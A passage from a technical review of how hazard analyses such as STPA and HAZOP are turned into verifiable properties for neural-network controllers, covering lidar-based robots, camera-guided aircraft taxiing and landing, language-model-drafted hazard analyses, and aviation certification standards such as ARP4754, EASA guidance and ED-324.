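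In all 31 studies, the smallest unit of analysis was a whole component, as it was for Hobbs and colleagues. Only two studies examined the system's development as well as its operation. All 31 produced safety requirements, four also produced test cases, and four proposed changes to the system's architecture. The survey lists no study that produced properties to prove about a network, although one combined STPA with model checking, another kind of formal verification. The sample is not exhaustive and omits the formation-flight study, probably because the search used phrases such as "machine learning" that do not appear in that paper's title or abstract.

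Qi and colleagues see treating the network as a single component as a gap, so they propose an extension called DeepSTPA. It adds control loops for each stage of development, from preparing the data to deploying the network, and for the layers inside the network. They applied it to an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning and found new unsafe control actions, including a developer writing an incomplete reward function and a layer extracting too little information from its input. The resulting requirements include adding more varied training data and rewarding the network more often during training.

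These requirements may be good advice, but none of them states what the brakes must do in a given situation. DeepSTPA examines the network in more depth than ordinary STPA, but it still produces no property that a verifier could check. Its requirements are about training, like the one that Hobbs and colleagues attached to the network's unsafe command.

The evidence that DeepSTPA finds more hazards than STPA is also thin. Qi and colleagues compared it with another team's STPA of an emergency braking system and rated the coverage of hazards as "partially" for STPA and "comprehensively" for their own method, but they did not count hazards. Analysing a diagram with more arrows will always identify more unsafe control actions, so the comparison would need to show that the extra ones matter.

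### STPA and HAZOP on the same system

According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), many people consider the causes identified by STPA a superset of those found by classical techniques based on reliability. Advocates usually base this claim on Leveson's point about faulty interactions between working components. A fair test would apply STPA and HAZOP to the same system and count the hazards found by each method alone, by both and by neither. Published counts of this kind are hard to find.

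The closest comparison may be the source of that emergency braking analysis, a 2021 study in which Sun, Li and Zio applied HAZOP, STPA and two other methods to the system. Qi and colleagues took from that study their criteria for rating a method, such as how comprehensive, costly or difficult it is. The lane-centring study by Becker and colleagues also used HAZOP and STPA, but each for a different purpose.

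*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a trial at Google in the method's favour. Two engineers spent five months part-time on an STPA of a service's reliability. They found defects and judged that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This suggests that STPA was worth the effort, although the engineers already knew about the incidents when they made that judgement. The trial does not show that HAZOP would have missed the same defects.

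Counting the hazards that neither method found requires a third source. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes an analysis identified with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime. A quicker option is the fish-count formula that Caseley and colleagues used. A HAZOP team and an STPA team would probably search more independently than two HAZOP teams, though they could still miss the same hazards if they worked from the same description of the system.

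### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

STPA is slow and repetitive, so researchers have started using language models for parts of it. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyze an app that recommends hiking trails. The model helped them list 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Analyzing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

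Some of the 50 hazards are useful, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. Others are missing features, such as the lack of a central dashboard. Hong and colleagues then designed safeguards for three hazards, which concerned personalization, monitoring and consent to data use, but not for the one about dangerous trails. They wrote a position paper and had no expert list to compare with, so nobody knows how many hazards the model missed or invented.

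*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to prevent a language model from skipping items. The program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. This guarantees completeness relative to the control structure, but the model also helps to draw that structure. If it lists 12 commands, it gets 48 slots, and if it lists 46, it gets 184.

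Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency braking system, a drug infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions identified per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. Without an independent list of hazards, the difference could mean that GPT-4o missed three quarters of them or that Claude divided the same hazards more finely. Tetteh and colleagues measured coverage by searching the text for keywords linked to 21 principles of their own, such as making constraints measurable. An analysis that follows these principles can therefore score highly even if it omits ways a drug pump can kill a patient.

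The models were also tested with 20 requests designed to provoke errors, such as made-up citations and skipped types of unsafe control action. Giving a model the 21 principles as instructions raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. Because the requests were deliberately difficult, this result does not show how often a model invents hazards in normal use.

Their work also shows why overlaps between hazard lists are hard to count. When they compared two models' analyses by shared words, the share of matching items was 43 to 61 percentage points lower than when they used another model to compare meanings. Any count of hazards "found by both" HAZOP and STPA would also depend on how the items were matched.

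*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with experts. Its 3,000 cases come from industrial safety analyses of cars, and all involve a car producing drive force when it should not. Nine models described what could happen in each situation and who was at risk, then rated the risk. Since the models received the malfunction and the resulting hazard as inputs, the test does not measure whether they can find hazards.

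Most models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. But the best score for describing the chain of events was only 0.20 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' remark that the models generally did well at this. For the overall risk rating, the best model scored 0.26 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common ratings equally. A simple program with hand-written rules scored 0.17, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

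The models also underrated some risks. Of the cases that experts placed in one of the three safety-critical classes, the models rated 14.9% as needing no special safety measures. When Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%.

The models' descriptions often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one case, the experts described a car on a downhill road with another vehicle 33 m ahead. The model described a "straight urban road" and gave no distance. To turn that hazard into a property, an engineer would need the slope and the 33 m to write the precondition.

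## Writing a hazard in terms of lidar readings and camera images

People describe hazards, such as a robot being too close to a wall or an aircraft being about to roll off the runway, in terms of positions and speeds. But a network that steers by lidar receives distances along laser beams, and one that steers by camera receives a grid of pixels, so the precondition given to a verifier must be written in terms of those inputs. The braking car did not have this problem because its network received the distance and speed directly.

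### Obstacles in lidar readings

A lidar sensor measures the distance to the nearest object along a laser beam. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used a Turtlebot, a small wheeled research robot, whose lidar has seven beams 30° apart and a range of one metre. The robot's network receives the lidar readings and the distance and direction to a target, but no map. At each step it chooses to drive forward or to turn left or right on the spot.

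An engineer can write a collision hazard almost directly on these inputs. For a similar robot with 11 beams, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, wrote:

x₅ ≤ 0.05 ⇒ action ≠ forward

Here x₅ is the reading straight ahead, as a fraction of the maximum range, and the other inputs can have any value. Two companion properties forbid turning left or right towards a close obstacle. The 0.05 is the measured distance the robot needs to turn away from an obstacle at top speed, which is a much better justification than the number in ACAS Xu's property 1 seems to have. The threshold works only if the measurement includes the distance the robot covers before its next decision, like the extra 2 m for the braking car. Otherwise, a robot at 0.06 could drive forward, arrive at 0.03 and be too close to turn away.

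The engineer also has to decide which readings to allow for the other beams. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) illustrates the same hazard on a robot with five beams. The precondition requires the front beam to read at most 0.05, its two neighbours 0.03 to 0.08, and the outer two at least 0.95. Each interval is 0.05 wide, so the property covers 0.05⁵ of the possible readings, or about one in 3.2 million, compared with one in 20 for the property with 11 beams. The five-beam property doesn't apply if only the front beam hits a chair leg.

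A broad precondition can forbid too much. In a dead end, with obstacles close on all three sides, the three properties together would forbid every action that Amir's robot has. Amir and colleagues therefore count driving forward as a violation only if the robot could have gone another way. They also use the beams 30° to the left and right to check for obstacles slightly to one side, which the front beam misses but the robot's body would hit. Half a metre from the robot, neighbouring beams are still 26 cm apart, so a table leg can fit between them.

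They trained 780 networks that all reached the target in at least 96% of training runs, and used a verifier to choose among them. Besides checking for collisions, they checked whether a network could alternate between left and right turns forever. That property comes from an engineering requirement, since a robot turning on the spot does no harm but never reaches its target.

### Properties collected from collisions

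Hand-written lists of safety properties leave gaps that researchers can measure. Each time the robot did something unsafe in training, Marchesini and colleagues counted how many of the properties' preconditions its sensor readings met. The average was below one, so in some of these cases no property applied.

Marzari and colleagues developed a program called CROP that writes new properties from such events:

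1. The simulated robot collides after choosing an action, such as driving forward.
2. The program takes the sensor readings from just before that action and makes a small interval below each one. These intervals are the precondition, and the postcondition is that the network does not choose the same action.
3. It compares the new property with others it has collected for that action, and merges similar ones.
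4. It tests the network on 10,000 random points from the preconditions. The more often the network chooses a forbidden action, the larger the penalty it receives in training.

The last step uses sampling instead of proof because proofs take too long to repeat throughout training. In a comparison by Marchesini and colleagues, an exact tool took over two and a half minutes, while 10,000 samples took 0.06 seconds and gave nearly the same answer.

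The merging rule ignores differences between beams that show no danger. Two properties count as different only if some beam has a dangerously short reading in at least one of them, below 0.09 in the paper's example, and the two intervals for that beam are more than 0.1 apart. Here is how the rule would treat two invented collisions of a robot with three beams:

| | Left | Front | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
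| Collision A | 0.78–0.80 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Collision B | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Merged property | 0.48–0.80 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.28–0.70 |

Only the two front readings are dangerous, and they are close together, so the program merges them into one range. This range usefully covers many positions that the robot never reached. But it does not forbid driving forward when the obstacle is at 0.01, because neither collision began there. A person would know that a closer obstacle is more dangerous and would have written 0 to 0.06.

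Each property collected this way starts from a recorded collision, so its origin is unusually clear. However, the program deletes its collection at the start of every training episode, so no list is left to verify at the end. For the final formal check, Marzari and colleagues returned to five hand-written properties and measured the share of each precondition in which the network chose the forbidden action. For networks trained with CROP, the averages ranged from 0.09% to 0.45%. These averages are small, but any average above zero means at least some networks violated the property.

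The five properties also predicted collisions poorly. Networks trained with hand-written properties had the second-lowest total of violations among the four training methods, but in an unfamiliar test environment they averaged 84.9 collisions, compared with 1.8 to 2.4 for the other three methods. Marzari and colleagues do not explain this gap, but some robots may have got stuck against an obstacle and collided with it repeatedly.

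Properties generated from experience also leave out some kinds of hazard. The obstacles in the training environments were boxes and cylinders, so CROP could not have generated properties for a glass door that the laser passes through, or for a staircase going down, which a horizontal beam cannot detect. The program generates properties only from collisions, so it would never produce one about blocking a fire exit.

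It also attributes the collision to the last action before it. A heavy robot moving fast may already be unable to stop several steps before the collision, and by the last step every action leads to a crash. Forbidding one of those actions achieves nothing, and a property requiring the robot to slow down sooner, which would help, is never collected. Bak and Tran's search backwards from the collision finds such early mistakes, but it needs a model of how everything moves.

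### Grading violations by severity

Verifiers normally treat all violations alike, whether a robot retreats a little too slowly or drives into someone. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) proposes an intermediate verdict, "abstract safe", for outputs that are tolerable but not ideal.

They tried this on a simulated robot that follows a person around a building using depth cameras and a person detector. From recorded runs they picked three risky situations, and for each they set strict and relaxed limits on the robot's speed and turning. If the person walks towards the robot, for example, it should back away quickly without turning, but backing away slowly while turning is tolerable. They then disturbed the input in three ways: a bright patch of light, noise on every input, and a patch with dead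 pixels.

| Situation | Bright patch | Noise | Dead pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approaches | Tolerable | Tolerable | Unsafe |
| Person walks away | Safe | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Person approaches from behind | Safe | Safe | Safe |

An ordinary check would have recorded three failures in the top row. The grades tell an engineer to deal with the dead pixels first.

Hazard analysts also rate severity, but they base it on what happens to people. Here the grade depends on the robot's command, and whether a slow retreat is tolerable depends on the available room. If a person walks at 1.4 m/s towards a robot that backs away at 0.5 m/s, a gap of 1 m closes in 1.1 seconds. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the grades rest on the analyst's judgement. In another of their examples, mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign is graded tolerable because both are critical signs. That makes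 sense only if the vehicle slows and stops at both, which they suggest as a fallback.

Looser requirements are also easier to prove. In a test on 50 small photographs, the verifier timed out on 12 when the network had to identify the exact object, but on only 4 when it had to tell animals from vehicles. An analyst could be tempted to choose the grades after seeing which ones the verifier can prove, so the analyst should set them during the hazard analysis and give a reason for each limit.

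### Taxiing by camera

No formula specifies which images a precondition should cover for a controller that steers by camera, and the competition's image benchmarks have the same problem. When an aircraft is 5 m from the centre line, its camera records the runway from a particular angle, but the pixels also depend on the light, the weather and the tyre marks on the tarmac.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, study a taxiing system based on Boeing's TaxiNet. A camera on the right wing takes the images. From each one, a network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and the angle θ between its heading and that line. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

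φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

With p in metres and the angles in degrees, an aircraft that is 5 m off the line and parallel to it steers 3.7° back towards it. The main safety property is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, or

G [|p| ≤ w],

where w is half the runway's width. This formula follows directly from the hazard, but it concerns p and the network receives pixels.

Sydney Katz, who led the VerticalCAS study, and her colleagues bridged this gap in 2022 with a generative network, which produces images. The method works as follows:

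1. Train a generator that takes p, θ and some random numbers, called latent variables, and returns an image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones.
2. Shrink the problem. The original colour images had 200 × 360 pixels, and the researchers reduced them to 8 × 16 pixels in shades of grey. They also replaced the generator with a smaller one that imitates it.
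3. Connect the generator to the network that reads the images. The combined network has four inputs (p, θ and two latent variables), so a precondition can be a simple range for each.
4. Divide the possible values of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle over every latent value from −0.8 to 0.8.
5. Work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, then trace all the paths that end off the runway back to where they start. Any cell that is not on such a path is safe.

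ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues repeated this analysis for different numbers of steering commands per second:

| Commands per second | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

At one command per second, the aircraft provably stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading is close enough to the runway's direction. The remaining 10% of cells are undecided. In some of them, the aircraft is probably so close to the edge and pointing so far outwards that no controller could keep it on the runway. The earlier study also showed that an aircraft starting within 10 m and 10° of the centre line ends up in a small region near the line after 20 seconds.

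The fall to 0% comes from the cells and does not mean that frequent steering is dangerous. If the cells span 20 m in total, each is about 16 cm wide. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10° moves less than 1 cm sideways in a hundredth of a second. But if it was near the edge of a cell, it may now be in the next one, and the program must then include every position in that cell as possible. Over a hundred such steps, the calculated position can drift up to 16 m in a second, while the real aircraft could move only 0.9 m.

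### A runway made of lines

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) object that researchers test generative models only on samples, which doesn't guarantee that the models represent the camera correctly. For an aircraft landing by camera, Santa Cruz and Shoukry replace the generative model with the geometry of a pinhole camera.

Their runway consists of two parallel lines, 3,000 m long and 40 m apart. Each pixel is 1 if one of the lines passes through it and 0 if not. In such a camera, a point x metres to the side and z metres ahead appears at a distance from the centre of the image proportional to x/z. An edge of the runway 20 m to the side therefore appears twice as far from the centre at 500 m as at 1,000 m. Dividing one variable by another is a problem for verifiers, because a network of on-or-off units can only represent functions made of flat pieces. Santa Cruz and Shoukry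 solve this in four steps:

1. They describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image, instead of in metres. The division then happens in the change of variables, outside the network.
2. A pixel is 1 if a runway line crosses one of its four sides. This test only compares signs, which on-or-off units can do exactly. It takes 68 units per pixel for each line, or 34,816 for both lines in a 16 × 16 image. The researchers set the weights by hand, without any training.
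3. They connect this camera network to the learned controller.
4. They divide the possible positions into small regions and use the aircraft's equations of motion to work out which commands are acceptable in each. A verifier checks that the combined network gives only those commands.

The last step is a good way to get from a hazard to a network property because the acceptable commands come from the requirement for the whole aircraft, though they can only be as good as that requirement. Santa Cruz and Shoukry give as examples "the aircraft eventually reaches an altitude of zero with its nose level" and "it never passes the 3,000 m mark". An aircraft that touches down in a field 200 m to the left of the runway satisfies both, and so does one that hits the ground much too fast. Their framework accepts other formulas, so an engineer could add limits on sideways position and descent speed. They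 applied the framework to a network that had learned to land by imitation.

### Images that neither model produces

Both methods turn a statement about images into one about positions, which requires an assumption about the camera. A proof that uses a generative network holds if every image the camera will take is close enough to one the generator can produce, while a proof that uses the geometric model holds if the camera's images show two sharp lines and nothing else.

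Low sun on a wet runway can violate either assumption. The geometric model cannot represent glare, because a pixel in it can be bright only where a runway line crosses it. The generator might represent some glare if its training images included it. But nobody assigned a meaning to the latent variables, so a range of −0.8 to 0.8 does not correspond to any particular amount of sun or cloud.

A dirty lens is worse because the error persists. Suppose a smear makes the network's estimate of p wrong by a constant 3 m. The steering rule corrects the aircraft's course until the estimated position is zero, so the aircraft settles 3 m from the centre line. With a larger error it would leave the runway, and the proof would still be correct for the generator's clean images. Neither model contains a fuel truck on the runway, so a controller that drove into one would still satisfy every property described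 here.

A HAZOP team that applied "no" and "erroneous" to the camera signal would probably think of dirt and glare within minutes. The harder task is to build a separate model of what the camera would see for each entry on the worksheet. The bright patches and dead pixels in the person-following study are simple models of this kind, but they change only images recorded in three situations. Until someone builds a model for a smeared lens, the team can write a requirement for the whole aircraft, such as stopping if the camera is dirty, but it cannot specify a property of the network that reads the images.

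Researchers can also check part of the assumption directly. The cGAN benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, uses a generator that draws a vehicle at a requested distance ahead of a car. A discriminator estimates the distance in the finished image, and the property requires this estimate to be close to the requested distance. This can catch a generator whose images don't depend on the requested distance. But a generator and a discriminator that learn from the same images could make the same mistake. If the generator draws a vehicle 15 m away when 20 m is requested, and the discriminator estimates 20 m, the check passes. Even a perfect score would not show that the generator can produce every image a real camera takes.

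### From the runway to a linear approximation

To avoid the errors that build up at 100 commands per second, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues developed a method for an aircraft that adjusts its steering continuously. Tools that track continuous motion cannot handle the network itself, so the researchers fitted a linear function to its output around each cell and added a margin on both sides. A complete proof then has three parts:

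1. Around each cell, the network's output stays within the margin of the linear function.
2. A reachability tool works out where the aircraft could go if the steering took any value within the margin.
3. None of the paths from the starting cell leaves the runway.

By this method, 84% of the cells are safe. But the researchers had estimated the margins from observed differences between the network and the linear functions, so they still had to prove part 1. They used α,β-CROWN and another verifier, which settled only about a fifth of the cells. Most of the α,β-CROWN queries timed out, even with a limit of 12 hours each. Most of the settled cells passed, but in a few the network exceeded the margin by about 5%. The researchers widened every margin by 10% and repeated the analysis, which found 83% of the cells safe. That figure depends on margins that nobody has proved for most of the cells.

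They then turned the hard queries into a competition benchmark, LinearizeNN. Its property is part 1 alone:

A·x + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U

Here x is the input, f(x) is the network's output, A·x + b is the linear function, and L and U set the margin. This query is a sensible one to give to tool developers, because better tools for it would help complete the safety proof. But if each of the benchmark's 60 instances covers one cell, solving them all would settle at most 60 of the 16,384 cells.

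Without parts 2 and 3, the property has nothing to do with staying on the runway. A network that always steers 10° to the right would pass even with no margin, because a linear function with A = 0 and b = 10 matches it exactly. A verifier could probably prove this in seconds. That network would steer an aircraft from the centre line to 10 m right of it in about five seconds.

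## Properties traced to requirements in aviation certification

Collins Aerospace, an American manufacturer of aircraft equipment, has trained a neural network to estimate how much longer a mechanical part, such as a bearing, will last. The network sends no commands to any machine, so it is not a controller, but it is a useful case because its developers started from requirements and published how they turned them into properties. Comparable records for learned controllers are hard to find.

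Collins studied the network with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in a project called ForMuLA, which ended with a report in April 2023. EASA says one aim was to identify formal methods that manufacturers could use to meet its certification objectives for machine learning. EASA's summary of the results, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, adds that the estimates are for maintenance on the ground.

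### Three kinds of property

The network receives measurements from several sensors over a window of time and returns the part's remaining useful life. An airline could then replace the part when it wears out instead of on a fixed schedule. Ladner and colleagues describe three versions of the network, all trained on the same data about parts that degrade in flight. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), which covers the first contest to use these networks, lists 5,500 to 28,000 units for them, compared with 300 for each ACAS Xu network.

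Collins proposed three kinds of property. The examples in this table are invented. In the first two, the network estimates 100 hours for the starting window.

| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Small changes in the measurements have little effect on the estimate | If four measurements change by up to 10%, the estimate stays between 90 and 110 hours |
| Monotonicity | The estimate does not rise when the measurements indicate more wear | If the vibration readings rise by up to 20%, the estimate is at most 100 hours |
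| If-then | Measurements in certain ranges give an estimate in an expected range | If every vibration reading exceeds a set level, the estimate is at most 50 hours |

A network that always returned 100 hours would satisfy the first two requirements for every bearing, even one about to break, so only an if-then property could rule it out.

### Traced requirements and chosen numbers

*Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) traces the content of these properties to requirements. It presents stability (its word for robustness) and monotonicity as mathematical versions of the estimator's "non-functional requirements", the engineering term for qualities that software should have, as opposed to the job it should do. The if-then properties are closer to describing the job.

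The proposers seem to have chosen the numbers in these properties themselves. The robustness properties change between 2 and 16 measurements at once, by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity properties use shifts of 5% to 20%. A script picks the windows at random from the test data, and changing its random seed gives a new set. The proposers vary the width of the ranges in the if-then properties to make some more complex than others.

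This spread is convenient for comparing tools, but the published description does not relate the numbers to a sensor's error, as with the robustness checks on ACAS Xu. If a vibration sensor is accurate to within 3%, a proof at 5% is enough, and a failure at 40% may not matter.

The recorded chain also starts from EASA's certification objectives rather than from a loss, and leads to a requirement for the estimator and then to a formula. That may be reasonable for maintenance on the ground. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), a paper on a similar estimator for jet engines, notes that airlines may rely on such ground-based monitoring only for maintenance tasks that do not affect safety. A wrong estimate would then cost money without endangering the aircraft. But Ladner and colleagues also mention informing pilots during flight of the condition of parts, and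 for that use the chain would have to start from a hazard.

### Every window and a few windows

The robustness requirement applies to every window of measurements the network might receive. If f is the network and ε the largest acceptable change in the estimate, it becomes:

for all x and x′, if x′ differs from x only by small changes, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

The network appears twice in this formula, so the property is a hyperproperty, which is harder to check with ordinary tools. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replace it with many local properties, each about one window x₀ from the test data. The estimate f(x₀) is then a known number. If it is 100 hours and ε = 10, the tool only has to show that f(x′) stays between 90 and 110, which is a pair of linear constraints.

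The local properties cover only windows close to one in the test data. Suppose 5% of the windows in service would violate the requirement. A random sample of 20 windows has a 36% chance of missing all of them (0.95²⁰), and a sample of 100 has a 0.6% chance. These figures hold only if the test data resemble the measurements in service. Kirov and colleagues call their set of local properties representative, but leave it to future work to calculate how well it approximates the global requirement.

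They check each local property with two techniques. Abstract interpretation computes a range guaranteed to contain every possible output, which proves the property if it lies within the permitted range. Simulation-based falsification runs the network on many inputs to search for a violation. Both techniques can be inconclusive. For example, suppose the permitted range is 90 to 110 hours. If the computed range is 80 to 115 and every simulated estimate falls between 93 and 107, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

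The study's public summaries do not give the number of properties proved, violated or left open. Kirov and colleagues write in their abstract that the numerical results "confirm the applicability of the approach". EASA reports that the demonstrations gave concrete evidence of how formal methods can support verification, but concludes that the tools need further development to handle larger networks with more inputs. The study therefore provides clearer evidence of how to write such properties than of how often a tool can prove them.

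### From a failure condition to a software requirement

Civil aviation has an established way to derive requirements from hazards. Two documents from the standards body SAE International describe it. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 covers the accompanying safety assessments. The process starts from failure conditions, which are the effects of failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in it. Failure conditions correspond roughly to hazards in STPA.

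1. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the aircraft's functions and the ways each could fail. They rate each failure condition as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety.
2. The rating determines how rare the failure condition must be and how rigorously engineers must develop the parts involved. The levels of rigour run from A, for parts that could contribute to a catastrophe, to E.
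3. In a preliminary system safety assessment, the engineers work out which combinations of failures could cause each condition. They then write safety requirements for the individual parts.
4. Software developers refine the requirements for their part into more detailed ones, and finally into code. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, they record the links in both directions.
5. A final assessment checks whether the finished system meets the safety requirements.

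Suppose an airline wanted to use the Collins estimator to decide whether an aircraft may depart. The failure condition is that a bearing breaks in flight because the estimate was too high. The airline replaces a bearing once its estimate is 50 hours or less, and no flight lasts longer than 10 hours. A bearing with less than 10 hours left can break on the next flight, so the safety requirement is:

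if the true remaining life is less than 10 hours, the estimate is at most 50 hours.

Both numbers come from the way the airline operates. An estimate 30 hours too high is harmless here, but one 45 hours too high could let a bearing break in flight. An estimate that is too low only wastes part of a bearing's life, but the robustness property does not distinguish between overestimates and underestimates.

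A verifier cannot check this requirement yet, because the network receives vibration readings and not the bearing's true remaining life. The engineers would first have to find out what readings a bearing produces when it has less than 10 hours left. If its vibration always exceeded a certain level, an if-then property could express the requirement. A bearing that broke without first exceeding that level would fall outside the precondition. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree* acknowledges a similar limit in its own end-of-life rule, which depends on estimated damage and therefore does not cover a failure that the model does not register.

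### The dispute over traceability

Trained networks cause trouble at the fourth step. Darren Cofer of Collins, who co-wrote the paper with Kirov, argues in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) that the usual traceability objectives are irrelevant to such networks. In hand-written software, a programmer can point to the lines that stop the chemical feed when the water stops. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so no layer or weight represents a decision that anyone could trace to a requirement.

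Traceability also helps engineers find behaviour that nobody asked for. They test conventional software against its requirements and measure which code the tests run. Code that never runs either has no purpose or is missing a requirement. Cofer points out that this check fails for neural networks because 100% coverage is too easy to reach. A network performs much the same multiplications for every input, so a single test can run every line of its code even when a requirement is missing.

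The objection applies to links inside the network, but engineers can still trace a requirement to a property of the network's inputs and outputs, as Collins did. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA still expects developers to verify a trained model against a formal specification of its requirements. Making that specification complete is harder. Clavière and colleagues doubted that engineers could do so for a network, and Cofer lists the completeness of requirements among the open challenges.

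Cofer and two colleagues used the verifier Marabou to analyze a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which is a learned controller. When two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, the network always turns its own aircraft away, as expected. But when an intruder approaches and is already at the minimum distance, the network does not turn away. Both checks clearly relate to collisions. The second found a fault because someone had thought to check for an approaching intruder, a case that coverage measurements would not have identified.

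Cofer proposes starting with level D functions, where a failure has only minor effects. Networks at this level would be tested as black boxes, with extra documentation of their data and operating conditions. For more critical functions, up to level A, he would accept only simple networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs. Their developers would have to justify the claim that no unintended behaviour remains, using formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. He does not expect complex networks, such as those that process images, to meet these objectives yet.

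### Guidance in late 2026

EASA's main guidance on learned components is its *Concept Paper Issue 2* of March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* summarizes its demands on a trained model:

- measurable bounds on how well the model generalizes to new inputs;
- verification of its requirements against a formal specification;
- evidence of stable and robust behaviour throughout the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work), including unusual cases.

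The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is preparing rules under a task called RMT.0742. To write them, it plans to use the findings of MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning. MLEAP concentrated on representative data, generalization and robustness. All three concern how well a model has learned its task, so checking them would not reveal a hazard missing from the model's requirements.

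A joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a more detailed standard, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). A committee presentation that August, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, still lists ED-324 among the standards under development. As of October 2026, the standard's publication remains unconfirmed.

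Cofer outlined an early version of this process in 2023. Developers use a subsystem's requirements to define the operational design domain and the training data. They then check the trained model for generalization, stability and robustness, implement it on the aircraft's hardware, and verify the requirements again there. In this outline, stability concerns small changes around the training data, while robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. By these definitions, the Collins robustness properties are closer to stability.

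Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address similar problems in road vehicles. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, then argue, with evidence, that the component meets them.

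| Document | Status | What it asks of requirements and properties |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4754 and ARP4761 | In force as recommended practice, both revised in 2023 | Requirements derived from failure conditions and checked for correctness and completeness |
| EASA *Concept Paper Issue 2* | Guidance since 2024, with rules in preparation | Verification against a formal specification, plus stability and robustness |
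| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft released for comment in 2025, publication unconfirmed | In the 2023 outline, verified requirements and no unintended behaviour |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Identified hazardous scenarios and an acceptable remaining risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Requirements for the AI component, derived from those for the vehicle |

None of these documents requires a developer to prove that a list of hazards is complete. ARP4754 comes closest, because it says engineers must check completeness, but they do this through reviews, checklists and analysis. SAE International's most recent guidance on applying the document, *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), contains recommendations, not regulatory requirements. In Cofer's outline of ARP6983, the training data must be complete relative to the operational design domain. This is relative completeness again, since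 the data can be complete and still lack a condition that nobody included in the domain.

A justified and reviewed list is therefore enough for certification, although reviewed HAZOP studies in process plants have missed a substantial share of the hazards that later came to light. ISO 21448 explicitly allows for such omissions. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and it requires evidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low. That evidence must come largely from driving and simulation, because a proof of an input-output property covers only a situation that someone has already described.
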